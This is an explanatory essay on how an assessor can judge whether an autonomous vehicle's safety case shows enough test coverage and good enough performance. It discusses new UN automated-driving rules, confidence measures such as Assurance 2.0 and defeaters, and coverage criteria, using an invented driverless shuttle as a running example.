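# How an assessor can justifiably judge that an autonomous system was tested in enough situations and did well enough

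## What the assessor is given and has to decide

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as driving a bus or steering a ship, without a person controlling it from moment to moment. Its developer tests it before putting it to use, and often has to persuade an assessor that the testing was enough. The assessor is a person or organisation independent of the developer, such as a government authority or a technical inspection body, that judges whether the developer's case for safety is sound. The assessor usually did not choose the tests and works largely from the developer's records.

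The assessor has to decide whether the tests covered a reasonably comprehensive set of the situations that the system will meet, and whether the system did well enough in them. People tend to ask both as one question ("was it properly tested?"), which hides the fact that a clear yes to one can come with a clear no to the other.

### The safety case and the evidence in it

Engineers call the developer's submission a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Fields other than driverless cars use safety cases too. The UK military aviation rule *RA1205 Issue 8* requires one for every air system on the country's military register, and divides it into one or more claims, an explicit argument and supporting evidence.

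Outsiders tend to overlook the argument. Suppose the claim is that a vehicle notices pedestrians early enough to stop, and the evidence is a set of test records in which it stopped for a dummy every time. The assessor also needs an argument for why those records support the claim, including, for example, why a dummy is a fair stand-in for a person and why stopping at noon on a dry track is evidence that the vehicle would stop on a wet evening in town.

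HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposes that the safety case report for low-speed automated vehicles contain evidence about the vehicles and how they operate, the safety analysis, the testing, and the safety management systems of the companies involved. The report also contains a safety argument, which has to show that this evidence is "sufficiently complete and comprehensive" to support the claim of acceptable safety. The developer therefore has to argue that its own evidence is complete, including that the vehicles were tested in enough situations, and the assessor has to decide whether to believe that argument.

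The car industry's older safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, cover hardware and software failures and functions that fall short of what the task needs. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these standards are insufficient for the higher levels of automation, partly because machine-learning components behave probabilistically. It uses UL 4600, a standard built around a safety case, to help close the gap. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, justified confidence in an autonomous system requires a compelling safety case, though this leaves open whether such a case is also sufficient.

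The "stated environment" in the definition is called the operational design domain (ODD). It is the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, traffic) for which the developer designed the system. A narrow ODD leaves less to design, test and assess. For example, a shuttle that never leaves one town route does not need to be designed or tested for merging onto a motorway.

A situation is a combination of surroundings, other actors and the system's own condition that the system can meet within the ODD. For example, a vehicle with mud on its camera lens is driving down a narrow street in rain, towards a parked van with a child behind it. A scenario is a described sequence of events that can be run as a test. In one scenario, the child walks out from behind the van two seconds before the vehicle arrives, and in another she waits and then runs. Each scenario includes many situations, but no finite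 number of scenarios covers every situation in the ODD.

People can disagree even about who counts as an actor. In May 2026 a UN working party on automated vehicles considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that the draft rules already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some of them then asked whether a vehicle would have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter to a later session. Somebody has to decide which animals count before anyone can say what share of the relevant situations the tests included.

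Four kinds of evidence turn up in most safety cases for vehicles.

- **Hazard analysis** comes first. Engineers search systematically for ways in which the system could cause harm, and the hazards they find suggest which scenarios to test.
- **Simulation** runs a software model of the vehicle through a software model of the world. It is cheap enough for thousands of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage, though its results concern the model until somebody shows that the model matches the vehicle.
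- **Track tests** put the real vehicle on a closed site with props and dummies. They are slow, so there are few of them.
- **Road trials** put it in real traffic, usually with a person on board or at a distance who can take over.

The developer chooses the situations in simulator and track tests, whereas road trials depend on what the system happens to encounter. Road trials can therefore reveal things that nobody thought of, but they can also run for months without producing the event that the assessor most wants to see.

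An assessor who cannot tell from a system's design why it acts as it does has to rely more on test records of what it did. In some newer vehicles, a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. A Japanese paper of October 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, raises the concern that these end-to-end systems give little insight into how they reach decisions and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce.

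### Why the judgement now has legal weight

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, approved common rules for automated driving systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It voted separately on UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under a 1998 agreement, because the two treaties have different members. The two sets of rules are identical, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

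The texts require the manufacturer to submit a safety case and run a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks over the product's life. Auditors examine that system, and the manufacturer must also keep monitoring its vehicles once they are on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley draws the same contrast in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), noting that the draft had no single clear-cut measure of performance.

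When a rule fixes a maximum stopping distance, an official only has to check the measured distance against the limit, because the people who wrote the rule already decided what was good enough. Under a safety-case rule, much of that judgment passes to whoever reads the file. Inside Global Tech (2026), describing the drafts in May, gives the standard as a system at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for its coverage of reasonably foreseeable conditions. These phrases cover both of the assessor's questions, whether the system did well enough and whether it was tested in enough situations, but neither gives a numerical threshold.

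According to Inside Global Tech, the assessor depends on the jurisdiction: the type approval authority under the UN Regulation, or a designated assessor under the Global Technical Regulation. A type approval authority is the national body that approves a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. Countries in the 1958 agreement, which covers the UN Regulation, recognise one another's approvals, so a model approved in one can go on sale in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which covers the Global Technical Regulation, has no such provision.

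Mutual recognition makes a single judgement much more consequential. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they would bind only the authority granting the approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This division of labour is sensible, but if the granting authority accepts a weak argument, the receiving countries have no routine review that could catch the mistake.

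Neither text yet works as a uniform binding rule. The June vote is commonly called the adoption of Regulation No. 185, but the treaty requires a further step. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and that it will enter into force on the date of its adoption. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027. With the 62 parties that CTV News counts, 13 objections would stop it, which looks unlikely after a unanimous vote. A party can also accept the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from the day it enters into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put entry into force roughly one month after the June vote, but the formal notification rules that out for Regulation No. 185. The official text is UN document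 ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, together with the amendments that the World Forum accepted in June.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26, by contrast, does not bind manufacturers in a country until that country adopts it. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that the World Forum's vote establishes the regulation, and each party is then expected to start its own national process to adopt all or part of it, or to give notice that it cannot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a docket in July 2026 on updating its voluntary guidance, with the safety case as one possible chapter, and plans to take comments until July 2027. The European Union has had type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

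The people who will apply the new rules are still working out how. A British paper of September 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, points out that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. It raises the question of whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a separate guidance document is being prepared to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies interpret the rules in the same way. A new workshop on implementation first met on 15 October. Better guidance will probably remove some of the mismatches, but it seems less likely to settle how much evidence is enough for a particular vehicle on a particular road.

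### An invented shuttle

Suppose that a developer wants to run a driverless shuttle on a 12 km route through a town. The shuttle, the town and all the figures are invented. (A real one might raise a question of classification first: GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a UN status report that names urban shuttles among the uses that may need their own vehicle category in future.) The developer hands the assessor a safety case with these results:

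- 4,000 simulated scenarios, of which the shuttle passed 3,992.
- 57 of 60 coverage boxes filled. The developer has sorted the situations on the route into 60 kinds, and counts a box as filled when at least one test falls into it.
- 60,000 km of supervised road trial without an injury.

The shuttle passed 99.8% of its scenarios, the tests reached 95% of the boxes, and the road trial amounts to 5,000 trips over the whole route. Although these results look strong, the two percentages measure different things, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can differ.

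If the developer runs another 4,000 scenarios, all in boxes it has already filled, and the shuttle passes every one, the pass rate rises to 99.9% but the three empty boxes stay empty. If the developer instead runs one scenario in each empty box and the shuttle fails all three, coverage reaches 60 out of 60 and the pass rate barely changes, at 99.7% (3,992 out of 4,003). The developer has then found three kinds of situation in which the shuttle failed the only test it took, but someone who saw only the coverage and pass rate would probably think the file had improved.

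The overall pass rate of 99.8% doesn't show where the eight failures in the original file occurred or how serious they were. If the developer spread its scenarios evenly, each filled box holds about 70 of them. Eight failures spread over eight boxes might be bad luck in borderline cases, but eight in one box would mean that the shuttle fails about one time in nine in that kind of situation. The pass rate also treats a jerky stop and a struck pedestrian the same, as one failure each.

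Coverage and performance are worth judging separately because gaps in coverage and uncertainty about performance call for different remedies. Both judgments seem to serve the same goal, since the town wants to know how safe the shuttle will be in service, and coverage matters only because untested situations might hide bad results. But more tests of the same kind can only sharpen the estimate of how the shuttle does in the 57 tested boxes. They can't show what happens in the other three, or in a situation that belongs in none of the 60.

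The road trial is both a result, since nobody was hurt, and a sample of the situations that arise on the route. But a supervisor was present throughout, and the absence of injuries doesn't show how often that person stepped in or what would have happened otherwise. All 5,000 trips also covered the same 12 km, in whatever weather and traffic occurred during the trial.

The assessor could ask for more tests, but the developer could fairly reply that one can always ask for more. At some point the assessor has to sign or refuse, and to do that must decide what 3,992 passes, three empty boxes and 60,000 uneventful kilometres justify believing about the shuttle.

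## When belief in a safety claim is justified

Suppose the safety case for the invented shuttle claims that it injures someone less than once per million kilometres. The shuttle's actual injury rate is a fact about the shuttle and the town, whether or not anyone knows it. The assessor's confidence is how strongly the assessor believes the claim. For the same shuttle, an assessor might be 60% confident that the rate is below one injury per million kilometres and 95% confident that it is below one per ten thousand, because the second claim allows a higher rate.

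Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call a probability stated in the claim internal and the assessor's confidence in the claim external. They also give a formula that combines the two:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the confidence that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the shuttle's argument, expects one injury per million kilometres if the argument is correct, and guesses 50 if it isn't. The overall estimate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.45 injuries per million kilometres, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. With these invented figures, raising confidence to 99% would lower the estimate more than halving the claimed rate would.

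An assessor can also be very confident for a bad reason, such as trusting the developer because its engineers were charming, and still be right. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) ask whether confidence should measure how likely a claim is to be true or how justified we are in believing it, and note that there were no adequate answers. The main accounts of justification since then still differ on this question.

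They are easier to compare when the claim is smaller, for example that the shuttle stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Suppose 70 of the 4,000 simulated scenarios included this event, and the shuttle passed all 70.

### No credible doubt left

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in the dependability of computer systems, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they take their standard of justified belief, indefeasibility, from philosophy. A belief meets it when people have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific reason for doubt a defeater, which can concern a claim, a piece of evidence or the step from one to the other. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined them and decided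 to accept them.

The method splits the use of evidence into two steps. For the shuttle, the developer would first state what it measured, that the shuttle passed 70 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. It would then have to argue for a more useful claim, that the shuttle stops for such pedestrians on the real route. Many mistakes are made in inferring the second statement from the first. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a wartime example. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engine, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. But the data came only from planes that survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes hit in the engine tended not to return, so the armour should go on the engine.

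In Assurance 2.0, every step of the argument above the evidence should be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if the claims below it are. This usually requires an extra premise, called a side-claim. The shuttle's developer would have to state that the simulated camera view matches the real one closely enough, and that the 70 scenarios span the walking speeds, distances and light found on the route. A developer who leaves such premises unstated can easily forget to support them.

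The assessor also has to ask how much the evidence weighs. A useful measure, which the mathematician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false:

weight = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose a good shuttle always passes, and a bad one has a one in ten chance of failing each scenario, independently of the others. A bad shuttle would then pass all 70 about once in 1,600 attempts, so the ratio inside the brackets is about 1,600, which is very strong evidence. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulator has a fault that makes parked vans slightly see-through, so the shuttle spots every pedestrian early and even a bad shuttle passes everything. The ratio drops to about 10, and stays there even if the developer runs 7,000 scenarios instead of 70,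 because further passes in the same simulator do not help rule out the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude more generally that once tests have succeeded, another success is unsurprising, and the assessor learns more from a different kind of evidence.

When somebody attaches a defeater to part of the argument, the affected claim counts as unsupported until someone has investigated the doubt. If the doubt is right, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Otherwise, the developer can keep the record so that an assessor who later has the same doubt can see the answer.

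Doubts that nobody can remove fall into four grades. A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. A minor doubt poses a risk below the threshold, but many together might exceed it ("10 might be OK, but not 100"). A class of minor doubts is manageable if its combined risk stays below the threshold, and doubts are negligible if even many similar ones hardly matter. Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the final assessment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that Bloomfield and Rushby's categories miss doubts about outside developments that the developer can't control. For the shuttle, one such doubt is whether the town will open a school along the route next year.

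This standard is very demanding, and an autonomous vehicle may not be able to meet it. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and hold that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a vehicle driven entirely by one trained model. In *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby himself asks whether new kinds of system can, or should, be held to this criterion. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) worked with the company Wayve to apply Assurance 2.0 to a vehicle driven by a single trained model. Their paper, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, lists measuring confidence and managing leftover doubts among the method's remaining limitations. For a trained driving model, the inference from test results to safety will probably not be deductive,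 so the assessor will have to state the gap openly as a doubt, perhaps a large one.

### Striking doubts off a list

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein start from Francis Bacon's idea that a hypothesis gains support as people eliminate reasons for thinking it false. In their account, evidence supports a claim "unless" one of a list of exceptions holds, and the list always ends in an ellipsis because nobody knows every exception. Confidence in the claim grows as people identify these exceptions, called defeaters, and rule them out. They sort defeaters into three kinds, which the pedestrian claim can easily illustrate.

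- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, the shuttle once failed to stop for a dummy on the test track.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. All 70 simulated pedestrians might have been adults, in which case the test records could be accurate and the shuttle might still miss a child.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence itself. The records might come from an older version of the software.

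If the developer shows that no track test failed and that the software version was right, but has no answer about children, it has eliminated two of the three doubts. Goodenough and colleagues call this type of measure a Baconian probability. It records how many of the known doubts about the claim people have eliminated, whereas an ordinary probability estimates how likely the claim is to be true. This makes Baconian probability closer to a measure of justification.

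This method helps an assessor see what work remains, which here is testing with child-sized pedestrians. But the count can mislead. If a colleague raises a fourth doubt, such as that a low sun might blind the camera, the score falls from two out of three to two out of four, although the shuttle is unchanged and the assessor now knows more. A developer could also raise the score by adding doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording a rationale, the underlying assumptions and a severity for each defeater. The list of doubts seems more useful than the score, and an assessor would do better to read the hardest few than to count them all.

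A developer can also use the eliminative approach to organise a whole safety case, by starting from the claim "the system is unsafe" and trying to refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby support this in Assurance 2.0 as an alternative to a positive argument. They cite a report of its successful use on real systems, which came from work on the machinery that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

### Putting a number on confidence

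Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence instead. One family of methods uses Bayesian networks. An analyst draws a diagram of the relevant factors, with arrows showing which depend on which, and fills in probabilities. Software then calculates how a test result should change the other probabilities.

Bloomfield and Rushby build a small network that fits the pedestrian claim quite well. It contains the specification (here, what "stops in time" means), the system, the test result and the test oracle, which is the rule that decides whether a test counts as passed. They assume that the specification is 99% likely to be correct and that, if it is, the system is 99% likely and the oracle 95% likely to be correct. A successful test then raises confidence in the system only from about 98.5% to 99.49%. An incorrect system would still pass with a probability of 33%, largely because the oracle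 may be incorrect. This probability falls to 13% when they require a check that the specification is clear enough to test against. They say that they plucked the numbers "from the air" and that the network is valuable for trying out what-if questions. That seems right, since the network draws attention to the oracle, which the test record alone would not do.

Another family of methods uses belief functions, from a theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, which let an assessor represent ignorance separately from disbelief. An assessor might assign 70% belief to the pedestrian claim and 5% to its negation, and leave 25% uncommitted because nobody has checked the simulator. The claim's plausibility is then 95%, which is everything not committed against it. A single probability of 70% would not show whether the assessor had weighed strong evidence on both sides or had hardly any evidence.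 *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses a related scheme of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and carries these values through an entire safety argument.

The hard part in both families is combining confidence in several claims into confidence in the claim they support. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) criticized earlier work using Bayesian networks for not justifying its combining formulas. The choice of formula makes a large difference, as an example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows. Three subclaims have confidence 90%, 85% and 80%.

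| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, with no assumption about dependence | Add up the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later steps | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the claim | Take the average | 85% |
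| Each supports the whole claim in a different way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

An assessor who sees only the final percentage can't tell which calculation produced it. The shuttle's developer could claim 99.7% by treating the simulation, track tests and road trial as independent evidence for the same conclusion. If the developer used the track data to tune the simulator, the simulation and track tests aren't independent, and the figure is too high.

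The best-known examination of these methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They collected twelve proposals, tried to reproduce each proposer's worked example, and then changed the inputs to see whether the method still gave sensible answers. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. For two of the other three, they found no counterexample but also reproduced no worked example. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper overstates these results by saying that all twelve failed.

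Several counterexamples involve averaging. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, a plain average gives 90.5%, even if the weak subclaim concerns something that could kill people. The way an author divides up an argument can also change the average. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% with no new evidence.

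The most worrying counterexample for an assessor involves a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete. In the proposers' example of one Bayesian method, 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete gave 89.46% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list was complete to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because people must judge the argument logically sound before anyone calculates. Nobody would accept a subclaim with 5% confidence as true, so the calculation would never start. They also multiply by their confidence that the hazard list is complete, which gives 76.5% in the original example and practically zero in the altered one. They consider the splitting example contrived, since confidence in each small part should be lower than in the whole.

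The reply about hazard lists seems convincing, but the others depend more on the assessor. An assessor would easily reject a subclaim at 5% but might accept one at 70% as true. Averaging that subclaim with 19 others at 95% gives a total of nearly 94%, so the assessor would notice the weak one only by looking at the parts. The reply about splitting holds only if people lower their estimates when someone divides up the evidence, which they may forget to do. It is also telling that Bloomfield and Rushby recommended two simple formulas in 2024 and had withdrawn them for general use by August 2025.

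Graydon and Holloway's more basic objection is that proponents had usually offered neither controlled experiments nor historical studies of their methods. A single plausible example can't establish that a method is trustworthy. A method with known counterexamples might still do better on average than unaided judgement, but only such experiments or studies could show that. The 2025 method avoids the known counterexamples, but this is a weaker standard than showing that it is trustworthy.

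An assessor may still want numbers because people can interpret verbal estimates differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently and a disaster followed. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about seals in cold weather. They advise using the calculated figures to compare arguments and find weak spots, while giving little weight to the absolute values. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they also deny that any single measurement can capture confidence.

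People asked for a probability may also estimate something else. In one experiment, subjects read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", which cannot be true. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a later explanation that people were judging how well the evidence supported each description. If so, people are better at weighing evidence than the experiment suggests. But an assessor asked for the probability of a safety claim might likewise report how well the test results fit the claim and overlook how unlikely it was to begin with.

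### A true belief resting on a faulty simulator

Suppose the simulator does draw parked vans slightly see-through, and nobody has noticed. The shuttle passes all 70 scenarios, and the assessor concludes that it stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. This happens to be true. Was the assessor justified in believing it?

Philosophers know this kind of case from Edmund Gettier's paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true and perhaps reasonable belief, but most people hesitate to call it knowledge. The assessor is in a similar position, because a dangerous shuttle would also have passed.

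The accounts give somewhat different answers. Under Assurance 2.0, the belief was not indefeasible, because a doubt existed that would have changed the decision. But the 2024 paper's standard is that "we are confident" that no such doubts remain, and a careful assessor could have been confident and wrong. On the eliminative account, if "the simulator hides failures" was never on the list of doubts, the score was incomplete without anyone knowing. If somebody had removed it after a poor check, the score was wrong. A numerical method would have given the fault some probability, and the result would be only as good as that guess.

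It helps to judge the assessor separately from the evidence. An assessor who never asked how the developer had checked the simulator was not justified in signing, however well the shuttle performs on the road. One who asked, saw a sound comparison with track data and looked for contrary evidence acted reasonably. Even so, the 70 passes did not support the safety claim, and the assessor should reopen the judgement once the fault is discovered. The shuttle may still be safe, but its developer needs other evidence to show that.

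A milder version of this case probably happens often. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper describes a test oracle that its developers had validated thoroughly against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed slightly since then, the validation doesn't show whether the oracle judges the changed parts correctly. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give the validation no weight.

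### Safety work that cannot change anyone's mind

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people feel assured without giving them matching knowledge of how safe the system is. This could happen with the shuttle in two ways. Another 4,000 runs in the faulty simulator would come out well whether or not the shuttle was safe. Or a review might uncover a real problem, but the launch date is fixed and everyone present finds a reason to dismiss it. In both cases people do a lot of visible work, but no result would have led them to refuse the launch.

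An assessor can check for this by asking the developer, before a test begins, which result would make it withdraw the claim. "Two failures in 70 runs" is a usable answer. If the developer can't name one, passing the test should add little to the assessor's confidence.

The second way is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information so that it supports what one already believes. Safety cases are prone to it because people write them to support a conclusion. The standard example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. There is little evidence about how often this happens in safety case review. The concern is based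 mostly on general psychology and on accident inquiries, which look at cases that went wrong. In their safety argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list personal bias alongside insufficient test coverage as a source of doubt that people should examine.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticizes safety cases mainly because they invite confirmation bias. She says that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, whereas safety engineering should look for ways it could be unsafe. She also objects that supporters had little empirical evidence that safety cases work better than the alternatives. Wassyng and colleagues, quoted by Goodenough and colleagues, object that safety cases lack an objective, repeatable way to establish how confident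 one should be, which other branches of engineering would expect.

Supporters can answer the point about bias fairly well. The eliminative approach does much of what Leveson asks for, since it starts with reasons why the system might be unsafe, and Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of the developer's job. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that such reviewers usually arrive late and only occasionally. The conflict of interest remains, because a developer who writes both the doubts and the answers can choose doubts it can answer. An assessor therefore needs to add its own doubts and, as a later section discusses, run its own checks.

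The supporters' position is weaker on the lack of empirical evidence. They can point out that the alternative, fixed safety rules, has a poor record as well. Graydon and Holloway recount that a British committee in the 1970s found that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date around the time they took effect, which is partly why Britain turned to safety cases. That is a reason to distrust fixed rules, but it doesn't show that safety cases lead to fewer accidents. Wassyng and colleagues' demand for a repeatable measure also remains unmet, given the problems with the numerical methods. Two competent assessors could still read the shuttle's file and disagree. If both write down why they dismissed each doubt, as *Defeater Cards* recommends, they can at least find the doubt they disagree about and ask the developer for evidence on it.

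## What test coverage measures

Readers of the shuttle's file will want to know whether the tests left anything out. The developer reports that the tests reached 57 of 60 boxes, or 95% coverage. Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests included, and the coverage criterion is the rule for drawing up that list. The percentage therefore depends on the list as much as on the tests.

Engineers need a coverage criterion because a self-driving vehicle can meet practically endless inputs. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that a criterion gives engineers a structured way to choose inputs and decide when to stop testing. Their review, which ran to August 2019, collected 125 papers and kept only the 26 that dealt with coverage-based testing.

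### What each kind of coverage would miss

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) tells two invented stories about a courier robot that drives itself through a town. In one, an ice-cream van comes round the corner with an object on its roof that looks to the robot's sensors like a missile or a tank gun. The robot starts an emergency manoeuvre, swerves across the oncoming lane and goes through a garden fence. In the other, the robot is scanning for ice in cold weather when cars pile up ahead. It steers onto the grass to stop before it reaches a crowd of children. But the software cannot handle the snow covering the grass, and the robot slides towards the children with its brakes locked.

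Whether tests would have revealed these faults depends partly on what the testers counted.

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during at least one test. Suppose a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather but has no code for snow. Tests in those three kinds of weather could run every line without revealing the omission. Code coverage is even less informative for a vehicle driven by a single trained model, because the program does much the same calculation on every camera image.

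Requirements coverage is the share of the written requirements that the tests checked. If the requirements don't include coping with snow, coverage can reach 100% without any test of how the robot handles it. A harder problem is that a robot could pass every test of a requirement to get away from an attacker and still drive through a fence.

To measure scenario coverage, testers count how many of the scripted sequences of events on a chosen list they have run. The list might well include a pile-up in which the robot leaves the road and stops, a test it would pass if it stopped on dry grass. Alexander and colleagues expect that testers will explore a fairly small set of scenarios narrowly, whereas much of the interesting behaviour begins once the robot has left its expected course.

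Operational design domain (ODD) coverage is the share of the conditions in the ODD that the tests included. It would reveal the missing snow test if the ODD lists snow separately. If the ODD lists only "winter weather", a test on one frosty day would cover that item. Such an ODD is also unlikely to mention ice-cream vans. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of coverage that also includes behaviours and hazards within the ODD, so an assessor should ask which definition the developer is using.

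Situation coverage is the share of listed kinds of situation that the tests included. Alexander and colleagues propose it because people who list what exists in the outside world are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes. Somebody listing types of ground and weather will probably include snow, even if the programmers forgot it. A list seems much less likely to include a van with a strange object on its roof. A later section discusses whether a list includes everything relevant.

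Researchers don't use these names consistently. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) cites a definition of a scenario as several scenes that develop over time. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measures scenario coverage from snapshots.

### Nineteen boxes or sixty

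Alexander and colleagues illustrate situation coverage with a small grid. A simulator can draw roads at any angle, which gives far too many possible maps to test, so they let roads leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west. Each direction either has a road or doesn't, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, or 15 without the one with no roads. The 15 are four dead ends, six shapes with two roads, four T-junctions and a crossroads. The grid also has four kinds of road user, which are car, bicycle, lorry and pedestrian.

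One possible rule requires the tests to include each junction shape and each kind of road user at least once, which gives 15 + 4 = 19 boxes. A stricter rule requires the vehicle to meet every kind of road user at every junction shape, which gives 15 × 4 = 60 boxes.

Suppose the 60 boxes in the shuttle's file come from this grid. The shuttle's 4,000 scenarios include every junction shape and every kind of road user, so they fill 19 of 19 boxes under the each-once rule, which is 100% coverage. But they never include a lorry at three of the four T-junction shapes, so under the every-pair rule they fill 57 of 60 boxes, or 95%.

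The difference can be much larger. If every test has one road user at one junction, 15 well-chosen tests fill all 19 boxes under the each-once rule but only 15 of the 60 pairs. The developer could then truthfully report either 100% or 25%, so a reader can't interpret a coverage percentage without knowing which rule produced it.

Pairs matter because some faults appear only when two conditions coincide. In an example from Alexander and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle's software doesn't allow for how long a lorry takes to clear a junction or how far its rear wheels swing out. The vehicle might pass lorries safely on a straight road and turn safely alongside cars, but still risk a collision when it turns at the same time as a lorry.

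The grid is only meant as a simple example, and it would miss the situations in both of the paper's stories, because it has no box for weather and an ice-cream van would presumably count as a car or a lorry.

### Adding more factors

The obvious remedy is to add factors such as weather, light and the state of the sensors. The number of boxes then depends heavily on how many factors the rule combines. If there are k factors with v possible values each, and the tests must include every combination of any t of them, then

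number of boxes = C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. For ten factors with four values each, this gives the following figures.

| Factors combined (t) | Boxes to fill | Boxes that one run fills | Lower limit on runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

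The number of runs grows more slowly than the number of boxes because each run sets all ten factors and so fills many boxes at once. The last column gives the number of combinations of values that any t factors can take. Each combination needs its own run, so this is the minimum number of runs, and developers usually need more. Covering all pairs or triples is still easy in a simulator, but a million long runs would be much harder, and real systems have more than ten factors.

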